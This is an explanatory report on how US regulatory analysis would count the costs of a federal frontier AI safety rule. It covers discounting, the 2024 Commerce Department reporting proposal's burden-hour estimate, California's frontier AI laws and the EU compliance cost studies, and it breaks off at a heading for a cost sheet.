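# What a frontier AI safety rule would cost: compliance, delayed innovation and forgone benefits in US regulatory analysis

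## How a US regulatory analysis counts costs

In a regulatory impact analysis, a US federal agency sets out the expected costs and benefits of a rule and its alternatives. Agencies prepare one before they issue a major rule, such as one on car safety or air pollution, and the White House reviews it. A federal rule on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, would almost certainly need one too. Some of the rule's costs would be familiar from other industries, such as auditors' fees and staff hours spent on reports. Others would be harder to see because they are benefits that arrive late or not at all, as when a useful model reaches the public two months after it was ready.

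### When an agency must write one

The requirement that federal agencies weigh a rule's costs against its benefits comes mainly from presidents. Legis1, a policy news service, notes in its summary of a Congressional Research Service report that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how agencies make rules but does not require them to compare costs and benefits. That duty rests on *Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in September 1993. Its preamble describes a regulatory system that protects health, safety and the environment "without imposing unacceptable or unreasonable costs on society". Under the order, an agency should adopt a rule only if it can reasonably conclude that the benefits justify the costs, and it may consider effects that cannot be quantified.

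The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews draft rules and decides which are significant. For each significant rule, the agency must send OIRA the text, a statement of why the country needs the rule, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. If the rule is economically significant, the agency must also quantify the effects as far as possible, analyze reasonable alternatives, and explain why it prefers its own choice, according to a Center for Effective Government guide to the process.

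A rule is economically significant if it will have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or if it will materially harm a sector of the economy, productivity, competition, jobs or public health, among other things. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), the public list of rules awaiting a decision, used this definition in May 2026. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million by executive order in 2023, and President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094*.

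The $100 million threshold applies to savings as well as costs. *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, found 345 economically significant rules in the federal pipeline in July 2026, up from 243 in the previous agenda. It attributed the increase to deregulation. A frontier AI rule with smaller effects would still go to OIRA, because a rule that raises novel legal or policy issues is significant whatever its size.

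OIRA has 90 days to review a rule, with one possible 30-day extension. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026) reports that reviews take about two and a half months in practice, and that OIRA reviewed 449 rules in 2025, 98 of them economically significant. The agency issuing the rule cannot publish it until the review ends, and it normally goes through review twice, once for the proposal and once for the final rule after public comment.

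Until 2025, this review applied only to agencies under the president's direct control. Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025) extended it to independent regulators by changing the definition of "agency". An AI rule would therefore face the same review whether Congress assigned it to the Commerce Department or to a body like the Federal Trade Commission, though Legis1 calls the legal status of the change uncertain.

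The GW Regulatory Studies Center, in its *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026), judged that impact analysis was becoming secondary to legal argument. The administration was mostly repealing rules, and OIRA had told agencies that it would clear some repeals in as little as 14 days if the old rule was plainly unlawful. A new AI rule would not qualify for this faster review.

### The instructions in force in December 2026

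The method for counting costs comes from Circular A-4, OMB's instructions to agencies for writing regulatory analyses. Executive Order 12866 leaves the method largely open. The version of the circular that applies in December 2026 is dated September 17, 2003.

OMB replaced that text in November 2023. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in January 2025, directed the OMB director to revoke the 2023 Circular and reinstate the earlier one. The order is best known for telling agencies to find ten rules to repeal for each new one.

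The short-lived revision of Circular A-4 would have changed how agencies calculated the costs and benefits of an AI rule. According to Xie's *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, it included a default discount rate of 2 percent and a recommendation on distributional weights, which let an agency count a dollar as worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported that the revision also dropped the older 7 percent rate and gradually lowered the rate for very distant effects to 1.1 percent by the second half of the next century. The revision also explained when agencies could consider effects on the whole world, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law noted in *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*.

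No further revision appears to have followed in 2026. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, treats that revision as rescinded and the 2003 text as guidance that still works. In March 2026, the Office of Management and Budget's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* set new rates for a different document, Circular A-94, but these do not apply to regulatory analysis. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, brought back the 1992 version of that circular, the source of the 7 percent rate.

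### What counts as a cost

A US regulatory analysis measures costs against a *baseline*, the world as it would be without the rule. If a developer already tests its models for help with bioweapons and would continue to do so without the rule, that testing is part of the baseline. The *incremental cost* is what the rule adds. If the developer spends $6 million a year on these tests and the rule would require $8 million a year, the incremental cost is $2 million a year.

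The baseline is unusually hard to set for AI because much current safety work rests on promises that companies could drop. If this developer would otherwise have abandoned its testing next year, the rule costs $8 million, but its benefit is also higher. Where more than one baseline is plausible, the 2003 Circular allows an agency to measure costs and benefits against each.

A rule's *opportunity cost* is the value of the activity it displaces, or of the best other use of the resources it takes up. If a company moves ten engineers from product work to federal paperwork, society loses what they would have built, even though the payroll stays the same. Likewise, a cluster of chips used for a week of safety tests cannot serve customers that week, whether the developer rents or owns it.

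Analysts value a displaced product by its *surplus*, which is what buyers would have paid above the price plus what sellers receive above their costs. Suppose a programmer would pay up to $300 a month for a new model but is charged $200, and serving the programmer costs the developer $80 a month. The programmer's surplus is $100 and the developer's is $120, for a total of $220 a month.

Suppose a rule keeps that model off the market for two months. The developer loses $400 in revenue from this customer, and an industry comment letter might well quote that figure. The loss to society is smaller because the developer also avoids $160 in serving costs and the programmer keeps using last year's model. If the older model yields a surplus of $170 a month, $50 less than the new one, the delay costs $100 in all. The 2003 Circular likewise measures the cost of banning a drug or food additive as the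 forgone surplus after allowing for substitutes. Much of the argument over what a hold on new models would cost is about how good the substitutes are.

Faster drug discovery is a benefit of AI, but if a rule delays AI, the resulting delay in new drugs counts as a cost of the rule. The rule's benefits come from preventing harms, such as a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen. When an agency reports large costs for an AI safety rule, a good part of them may therefore be delayed or lost benefits of AI.

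A *transfer* moves money from one party to another without using up resources, so it is not a social cost. If a developer pays a $1 million fine to the Treasury, taxpayers gain what the company loses, though the lawyers' time is a real cost. Competition can also produce transfers. When a delayed model loses customers to another American developer, much of the first company's lost profit becomes the second company's gain. The 2003 Circular makes an exception for money that leaves the United States for another country, which does count as a cost. A subscription lost to a rival in China can therefore count as a real loss, while the same subscription lost to a rival in California would count as roughly nothing.

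Agencies describe transfers separately from total costs and benefits. In an essay excerpted by Speck (2026), *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that this makes OIRA's analysis useless for rules whose whole purpose is to move money. Their argument is about tax and benefit programs and applies less strongly to a safety rule, but it is still relevant. A rule that shifted business from small AI developers to large ones might show modest net costs while changing which companies survive.

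### Discounting

Costs and benefits arrive in different years, and analysts convert them all to *present value*, their worth today. The formula is:

PV = X₁/(1 + r) + X₂/(1 + r)² + … + Xₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here X₁ is the cost or benefit at the end of the first year, Xₙ the one at the end of the last, and r the discount rate. Under the 2003 Circular agencies show their results at two rates, 3 percent and 7 percent, both net of inflation. For an AI rule that costs $100 million a year for ten years, they give:

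| Cost of $100 million falling in | Present value at 3 percent | Present value at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $97 million | $93 million |
| Year 5 | $86 million | $71 million |
| Year 10 | $74 million | $51 million |
| All ten years together | $853 million | $702 million |

The two discount rates reflect different assumptions about what a rule displaces. Seven percent approximates the average pre-tax return on private capital, so it suits a rule that displaces business investment, for example by leading a developer not to build a data center. Three percent approximates the return that savers get on long-term government debt, so it suits a rule whose costs fall on households, for example through higher subscription prices. An AI rule would displace some business investment and also impose some costs on households.

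A higher discount rate reduces the present value of distant effects the most, and safety rules tend to have their costs up front. Preventing $10 billion of damage thirty years from now is worth $5.5 billion today at the 2023 revision's 2 percent rate, $4.1 billion at 3 percent and $1.3 billion at 7 percent. For this reason, Legis1 expects the return to the old 3 and 7 percent rates to hurt rules with long-term benefits, such as climate rules.

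The point applies less clearly to AI, because many of the people who worry most about advanced AI expect the danger within a few years. For $10 billion of damage three years away, the two rates give $9.2 billion and $8.2 billion. That difference would be small compared with the uncertainty about whether the damage would happen at all.

Discounting also assigns a small cost to pure delay. A gain of $1 billion that arrives 60 days late loses about $5 million of present value at a 3 percent discount rate and $11 million at 7 percent. That is the full cost only if the whole gain still arrives, and some of it won't if patients who would have benefited die during the 60 days.

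### Effects without a price, very large rules, and effects abroad

Some effects of an AI rule will be impossible to express in dollars. Under the 2003 Circular, an agency should state an effect in dollars if it can, and otherwise in physical units, such as the number of cyberattacks avoided. If it can do neither, it should describe the effect in words and explain why it could not measure it. The agency should also say which of the unmeasured effects matter most.

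If unmeasured effects could be important, the Circular calls for *break-even analysis*, which calculates how large an unmeasured benefit must be to justify a rule's cost. An agency can do this without knowing the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe, but someone must then judge whether the required benefit is believable.

For rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more, the agency must also produce a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. It assigns probabilities to the uncertain inputs and calculates the resulting distribution of costs and benefits, often by running thousands of simulations, instead of giving a best guess with a high and a low case. For frontier AI, the inputs would include the pace of progress and the quality of the models already on sale. An agency would have little history from which to estimate either, so it would probably have to rely on expert judgment.

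The main analysis covers US citizens and residents, and an agency that chooses to look at effects abroad must report them separately from the domestic totals. The main figures for an AI rule would therefore leave out foreign costs, such as delaying a medicine for Indian patients, and foreign benefits, such as preventing a cyberattack on a German hospital.

### An example rule

As of December 2026, no binding federal rule governs the safety of frontier models. Developers work under voluntary commitments, including a White House accord of September 2026. One of the bills before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing program before deployment. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January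 2027 will lapse. An executive order cannot create a binding rule by itself, because an agency needs statutory authority to bind private companies.

With no actual rule to price, an invented one has to serve. The example rule is an illustration and not a proposal that anyone has made. It assumes that Congress has granted the necessary authority, and it applies to ten covered developers, companies whose models are large or capable enough to fall under it. A real rule might draw that line by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each of the ten releases two covered models a year, which makes 20 releases. The rule has five parts:

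| Duty under the example rule | Amount per year | Main costs to price |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports to the government | 40 reports | Staff time, which agencies express as burden hours |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 20 models | Specialists' time and computing power |
| Protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | 10 developers, all year | Security staff and equipment, and slower research |
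| An outside audit | 10 audits | Auditors' fees and the staff time to answer them |
| A hold of 60 days between the end of testing and public release | 20 holds | Surplus, economic growth and health gains that arrive late or never |

This illustrative rule could easily count as economically significant. The threshold of $100 million a year is $10 million per developer when spread over ten developers. Holds alone could reach it if each one cost users and developers a combined $5 million in surplus, or about $83,000 a day. At $833,000 a day, holds would cost $1 billion a year, and the agency would have to do the formal analysis of uncertainty. Both daily figures are small for a product with tens of millions of users.

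Other costs come from the rule as a whole. A small developer must spread the cost of the same reports and audits over fewer customers, and some founders may decide not to start a company. American developers could fall behind Chinese ones. The government has to pay people to read the 40 reports. Under the ten-for-one order, the agency would also have to find existing rules to repeal.

Adding all of these losses together would count some of them twice. If a better model helps find a treatment and a worker recovers sooner, that benefit is included in the health estimate and again in economic growth when the worker returns to work. A subscription lost to a Chinese rival may already be part of the surplus lost because of the hold. To calculate a total for the example rule, an analyst has to assign each loss to a single category.

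## Reporting hours: the 2024 Commerce Department proposal

The example rule's quarterly reports have a real precedent. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed that companies with the largest AI models and computing clusters report to it every quarter. BIS estimated that reporting would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year. The rule never took effect, but the estimate shows how an agency might calculate the cost of reporting under a new rule, and how little evidence it might have.

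### Who would have reported, and what

The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, carried out part of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Its legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies about the industries that supply national defense.

The proposal would have required a company to report if it conducted, or planned to conduct within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The requirement also covered companies that acquired or built a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, though real clusters run well below their theoretical peak.

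On the 15th of January, April, July and October, the company would email BIS a notice of these activities. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fill any gaps in its answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that no longer had anything to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

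The questions would cover how the company trained its models and protected the training process, who held the model weights, and how the company secured them. They would also cover the results of any red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, the fixes that followed, and any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS would send the questions only after a company had given notice, so outsiders had to estimate the workload without a final questionnaire.

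### How a questionnaire becomes burden hours

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants information from the public must first estimate the time and money it will take to provide it. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the usual formulas:

Burden hours = respondents × responses per year × hours per response

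Time cost = burden hours × hourly cost of the staff who do the work

If ten companies each file four reports a year and each report takes 50 hours, the burden is 2,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that comes to $200,000. Equipment, record storage and the government's own expenses are listed separately. Work that companies would do anyway is part of the baseline, so it is not counted.

The agency normally publishes its estimate for 60 days of public comment and then sends it to OMB, and the public has another 30 days to comment. OMB can approve a request for up to three years. Without a valid OMB control number, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring the questions.

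Agencies can usually find the number of respondents and reports easily. The hours per response are harder to estimate, and neither the Act nor OMB's regulations tell agencies how to do it. GAO found that when agencies had no data, they relied on professional judgment.

### Taking the 5,000 hours apart

BIS estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year but did not publish the figures it used to calculate it. It expected "between zero and 15 companies" to exceed the thresholds. If all 15 reported, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter. If only five did, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each. BIS expected all of these companies to be well-resourced technology firms, so it certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses.

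BIS never stated the 333-hour figure that commenters settled on. It described the 5,000 hours as the total for "all new respondents", which leaves unclear whether it counted companies that had already answered a mandatory AI survey in January 2024. BIS also did not explain whether it had used that survey, which would have been the obvious source of evidence on how long the answers take.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also gave no dollar figure. It planned to run the AI questionnaire under an umbrella clearance it already held for surveys of defense-related industries. Its 2019 justification for that clearance, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, allows for 28,000 companies at an average of 11 hours each, or 308,000 hours a year. The AI reports would have taken up 1.6 percent of those hours, and BIS saw no need to change the clearance's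 totals. But an AI company would have spent 333 hours, 30 times as long as the average respondent.

An umbrella clearance lets an agency skip the separate round of notices for each survey. The Niskanen Center (2025), a think tank, argues that public comment under the Act rarely improves a request and causes such long delays that agencies postpone or abandon useful ones. But an umbrella clearance can also hide the cost of a single survey. In June 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) listed the same 308,000 hours beside an annual cost to the public of zero. The zero probably refers to purchases such as equipment, not staff time, which BIS had valued at $8.4 million in 2019, assuming that three quarters of companies responded.

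Converting the AI estimate into dollars requires only an hourly rate. In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the salary of a federal employee at grade GS-13, $36.24 an hour. For a later survey of the chip industry, BIS's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* used $41.50, its figure for average pay in that industry. The policy analyst Will Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that a cost study of California's privacy rules put lawyers at $100.61 an hour. All three rates look low for frontier AI companies, so the table adds an assumed rate of $500, or about $1 million a year for a full-time employee.

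| Hourly rate | Cost of 5,000 hours | Cost per company if 15 report |
|---|---|---|
| $36.24 (federal employee, 2019) | $181,200 | $12,080 |
| $41.50 (chip industry employee) | $207,500 | $13,833 |
| $100.61 (lawyer) | $503,050 | $33,537 |
| $500 (assumed) | $2,500,000 | $166,667 |

The highest total is 2.5 percent of the $100 million threshold for economic significance. Staff time would have to cost $20,000 an hour for 5,000 hours to reach that threshold.

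### The objections

Three trade associations told BIS in October 2024 that its estimate was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and concluded that 333 hours understated the work. A report would need input from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, and from the lawyers who support them. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, called quarterly reporting "considerably more time-intensive than estimated". CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* states that the figure "vastly underestimates" the time and resources involved.

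None of the three offered its own number. That weakens their case, because the companies they represent were in the best position to know. Some of those companies had probably answered the January survey and could have counted the hours. A specific comment can change an estimate. According to GAO, the Food and Drug Administration first assumed that a pharmacist needs five seconds to hand a patient a medication guide, but raised its figure to three minutes after a distributor pointed out that some pharmacists would have to print the guides themselves.

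Part of the disagreement was about what the rule required. All three associations asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported and was still using. BIS had promised that a company with nothing new to report could send a simple notification, but the associations found the text unclear. A full report every quarter on an unchanged data center could easily take more than 83 hours, while a one-line email would take almost no time.

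All three also wanted fewer reports. The Chamber asked for one a year, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted two. CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. Switching from quarterly to annual reports would save less than three quarters of the hours, because a company with two new models a year would still have to describe both.

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that computing power is a poor measure of risk and that open-source projects often have no clear owner who could report on the model weights. The comments did not address the reporting hours.

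Rinehart cites one dollar estimate, from Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Wan told the trade publication PYMNTS that reporting could cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. For 15 companies, that would total $8.6 million to $12.2 million. At the lawyers' rate of $100.61 an hour, it would mean roughly 5,700 to 8,100 hours per company, at least 17 times what BIS expected. Pundi X is not an obvious candidate for the rule, and Rinehart does not explain how Wan arrived at the range.

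### Asking language models for the hours

Rinehart also tried to produce an independent estimate by prompting three language models to play a compliance officer at a covered company and estimate the hours for the first year. The estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude.

He concluded from this and from similar tests on the California rules that official figures are systematically too low. The evidence for the BIS rule is thin. One of the three models gave an estimate below 333 hours and another was only 14 percent above that figure, so the conclusion depends on Claude's estimate. The comparison is also uneven, because first-year hours include setting up a reporting system, while BIS gave a single annual figure.

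A more serious problem is that the models had no timesheets or staff lists to work from. Rinehart took the idea from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people, had language models imitate them, and measured how well the imitations matched. Rinehart had no interviews with compliance officers and no real answers to check the estimates against. The models' estimates varied fourfold on the same task, which suggests guesswork. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check.

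### How often federal estimates are wrong

GAO's 2018 review is a better reason to doubt burden estimates in general. GAO examined 200 information requests, the 50 largest at each of four agencies: the Internal Revenue Service and the departments of Agriculture, Transportation, and Health and Human Services.

In 76 of the 200 requests, the agency had not converted the hours into dollars, although OMB requires it, and OMB approved all 76. BIS's omission of a dollar figure was therefore not unusual. Agencies also left out fringe benefits, such as health insurance, in 84 of the 119 requests where employees would fill in the forms for their employers. For one food-assistance request, adding benefits at 33 percent of wages would have raised the cost from $356 million to $474 million. The same adjustment would raise the lowest figure for the AI reports from $181,200 to about $241,000.

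The auditors also found arithmetic errors. The Agriculture Department understated the record-keeping cost of food-origin labels by as much as $270 million. Health officials overstated the burden of another request by 12.8 million hours. The Transportation Department left 30 seconds out of a vehicle inspection task, which lowered its estimate by about 450,000 hours a year.

These errors include both overestimates and underestimates, so they do not show that agencies usually guess too low. GAO did not examine the Commerce Department, and its findings are relevant to the AI estimate mainly because they show how little checking such numbers get. Of 161 requests that agencies opened for 60 days of comment, only ten drew any comment on the burden estimate. The AI proposal drew several, but commenters had only a total and could not check the arithmetic behind it.

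### What the hours leave out

Employees' time on legal review should count as burden hours, and outside lawyers' fees should appear as a separate expense. BIS itemized neither, so readers cannot tell whether the 5,000 hours included time spent by the lawyers on the Chamber's list.

The hours estimate also excludes the risk that reported secrets could leak. The answers would describe how a company protects its model weights, which would be useful to a thief. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential, but SIIA objected to sending them by email, even as an encrypted attachment with the password in a separate message, because an intruder in the inbox could read both. If a leak would cost a developer $100 million and reporting added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak each year, the expected cost would be $100,000 a year, three times the developer's staff costs at the lawyers' rate. Both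 inputs are invented, but they show that even a small risk of a leak could cost more than the paperwork.

The burden-hour estimate rightly excludes the red-team tests themselves. The proposal asked companies for the results of any tests they had run but did not require them to run any, so the cost of testing belonged in the baseline. A duty to disclose results might still lead some companies to test less and others to test more, and burden hours would not measure either change.

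The government would have costs too. BIS expected companies to spend $664,000 worth of time answering its chip industry survey, and it expected to spend about $1.26 million itself on preparing the survey and analyzing the results. If AI reporting followed that pattern, it would cost the government more than it cost the companies.

### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, refers to the order as repealed. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the proposal but left the underlying statute in place.

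In August 2025 BIS asked OMB to extend the umbrella clearance. Its request, also titled *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), cites the Defense Production Act and two older executive orders but not the revoked one. It keeps the total at 308,000 hours and does not mention AI reports or list the 5,000-hour estimate separately, although the umbrella clearance could have covered a new AI survey of that size.

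### Pricing the example rule's reports

Under the example rule, ten developers file a total of 40 reports a year. At 83 hours a report, this takes about 3,300 hours and costs $335,000 at the lawyers' rate or $1.7 million at $500 an hour. If each developer instead spends 1,140 hours, as Claude estimates, the cost at $500 an hour is $5.7 million.

The associations may well be right that BIS's estimate of 333 hours is too low, but correcting it would barely change the total cost of the rule. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the reports would cost about $17 million a year at the $500 rate, a sixth of the threshold for economic significance. If holding back one finished model costs $83,000 a day, the low figure used earlier for the example rule, a 20-day delay would cost about as much as all 40 reports under BIS's estimate ($1.7 million).

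## Testing, security and audits: pricing the duties in California's frontier AI law

Reports are probably the cheapest duty in the example rule. Testing models, guarding their weights and paying auditors all cost more, and California already has laws that touch on each. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. SB 813, on independent assessment of AI systems, and AB 1405, on the people who audit them, became law in September 2026. An analyst can estimate the cost of each duty in these laws separately.

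### What California requires

SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the same threshold that BIS proposed for its reports. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists the duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. In the framework, the developer explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

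With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that leads to an injury, and 24 hours if the incident puts lives at imminent risk. It must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and send those who use it monthly updates on its investigation.

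SB 53 sets no minimum standard for testing or security. A developer could comply with a team of three or 300, as long as it describes its approach honestly and follows it. The paperwork should be light, because a developer can meet the reporting duty for new models through its system card, the document that often accompanies a release.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that duty, and the 2026 laws did not restore it. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations". Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary. A developer may still want an audit as protection against lawsuits over harm from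 a model, because a court can consider the audit, though it does not settle the case.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. The agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may assess the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors will pay an annual fee and follow rules on independence. These requirements could raise the price of an audit, at least at first, by reducing the number of people who can sell one. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the program. The state would bear that cost, although fees may pass some of it on to auditors and then to developers.

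Business groups objected to both laws, while OpenAI supported them. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce warned that AB 1405 would produce costly and inconsistent audits because the field lacks accepted methods and qualified people. The Business Software Alliance feared that California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

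The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* also describes the start of a state-level audit system. Each extra state adds filings, but a developer can reuse the same tests in all of them unless the definitions differ.

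### What each duty might cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) comes closest to a price list for frontier model compliance. The Future Society, a nonprofit, was arguing for stricter European rules on general-purpose AI models when it published the memo. The memo estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the most demanding of the drafts then under negotiation, for models of several sizes. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the estimated extra cost was about €1.4 million.

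The largest part, €644,042, pays for internal testing. The memo assumed a team of five working for a little over five months. Three are operations and legal staff at €200,000 a year each, and two are researchers at €424,906 a year each, the highest salary found in an Anthropic job posting for this kind of work.

Outside testing adds €410,201. Experts charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month for three months, while the developer assigns the equivalent of one and a half employees to help them. Including €30,000 in flat fees, a single evaluation costs about €216,000. The memo assumed a 90 percent chance that a model of this size would fail and need a second evaluation, which nearly doubles the expected cost.

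The remaining €360,000 covers technical documentation and a quality management system, the set of internal procedures by which a company checks its own work.

| Duty | Main cost drivers | Closest figure in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Staff and lawyers | €360,000 per model for documentation and a quality management system |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Specialists and computing | €644,042 per model, for salaries only |
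| Outside testers | Contractors and staff to assist them | €410,201 per model |
| Security of model weights | Security staff, equipment and researchers' time | None |
| Incident reports | Engineers' and lawyers' time | None |
| Whistleblower channel | Staff to run it and investigate | None |
| Yearly audit | Auditors' fees and staff to answer them | None, though outside testing is similar |

Incident reports and the whistleblower channel are unlikely to change the total much. A report that takes 200 hours would cost $100,000 at the assumed rate of $500 an hour, and most developers should have few to file because SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Assigning one employee half-time to the whistleblower channel would cost $500,000 a year at the same rate.

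More seriously, the memo omits the cost of cybersecurity, although Article 28b required an appropriate level of it. The memo also omits the cost of the computing power that tests use. But it overstates the cost of quality management by counting a new system for every model, when a company can set one up once and use it for later models.

A memo from The Future Society concluded that compliance would cost only 0.07 percent of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. That share is so low partly because the investment, almost €2 billion, includes the full price of chips that the developer can reuse. The same compliance bill, about $1.5 million, is 0.3 percent of the cost of a $500 million training run, which is still small but about four times the share the memo reported.

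### Where the "17 percent" comes from

People arguing about AI rules often cite a much larger figure, saying that complying with the EU AI Act adds 17 percent to the cost of AI. The number comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission ordered while drafting the Act.

The study assumed an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. It used standard tables from the German statistical office to estimate how many minutes each task would take under five requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight. The minutes add up to about 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. The study added €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's year, €5,000 for security tests and €500 for data. The total is €29,277 a year, or 17.2 percent of the development cost.

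The 17 percent figure is for one small, hypothetical system owned by a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. Renda and colleagues calculated that the cost would fall to €18,629, or 11 percent, by 2025 after allowing for existing practice and growing experience. They also assumed that only one system in ten would be risky enough for the requirements to apply.

Other accounts soon dropped these qualifications. A headline in DataGuidance's *EU* described the result as 17 percent of "total AI investment costs". Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced a Center for Data Innovation report that treated the cost as a burden on the whole European economy. The €31 billion matches the study's upper estimates for 2021 to 2025, which total €31.3 billion if every AI system in the EU has to comply and no company has made any preparations. If one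 system in ten is covered and existing practice is taken into account, that total falls to €2.4 billion.

In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS, the think tank that led the study, objected to this use of its work. It accepted that researchers could reasonably dispute its assumptions, including the one-in-ten share, but called the €31 billion figure a gross exaggeration. Even so, Marino and Lane's *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites the 17 percent figure as the most that the Act could add to the total cost of an AI system, which is closer to the original but still leaves out the €170,000.

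The percentage cannot sensibly be applied to a frontier model. Seventeen percent of a $500 million training run is $85 million, but the hours behind the figure would cost €10,977 whether the system cost €170,000 or €500 million to build. The figure also covers requirements for particular uses of AI, such as school admissions, rather than tests of whether a model can help with bioweapons.

Renda and colleagues excluded outside legal advice and did not price delayed market entry, which they described as a major opportunity cost. Both would matter for a frontier rule. They priced certification separately. Examining a single product would cost €16,800 to €23,000, while a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The €330,000 figure makes up most of the €360,000 in the 2023 memo, so the two estimates are not independent.

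### Britain and California

The British government commissioned a broader study. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) compared a baseline of no further AI rules with two options: a new central AI regulator and changes to the rules of existing regulators. It modeled how AI companies would respond to compliance costs, and what would happen if regulators banned some products, if customers came to trust AI more, and if uncertainty about the rules changed investment.

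Bans reduced the value of the AI market far more than the other measures. Greater trust could offset part of the loss, though the consultants had little evidence on this. They also warned that their totals might be too low because they had not modeled effects on research or on productivity in other industries. The annexes, Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, criticize the EU study for counting only compliance costs. The same criticism applies to any estimate of a frontier rule's costs that omits the hold.

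A modest cost per company can add up to an enormous total when a rule covers many companies, as California's privacy rules do. Analysts estimate the cost of such rules much as they estimate the cost of federal reports, from hours, wages and the number of companies. California put the initial cost of complying with its Consumer Privacy Act at about $55 billion, which *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cites as an example of expensive regulation. But the privacy law covers ordinary businesses throughout the economy. Ten AI developers would each have to spend $5.5 billion to reach the same total.

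### A cost sheet for the example rule

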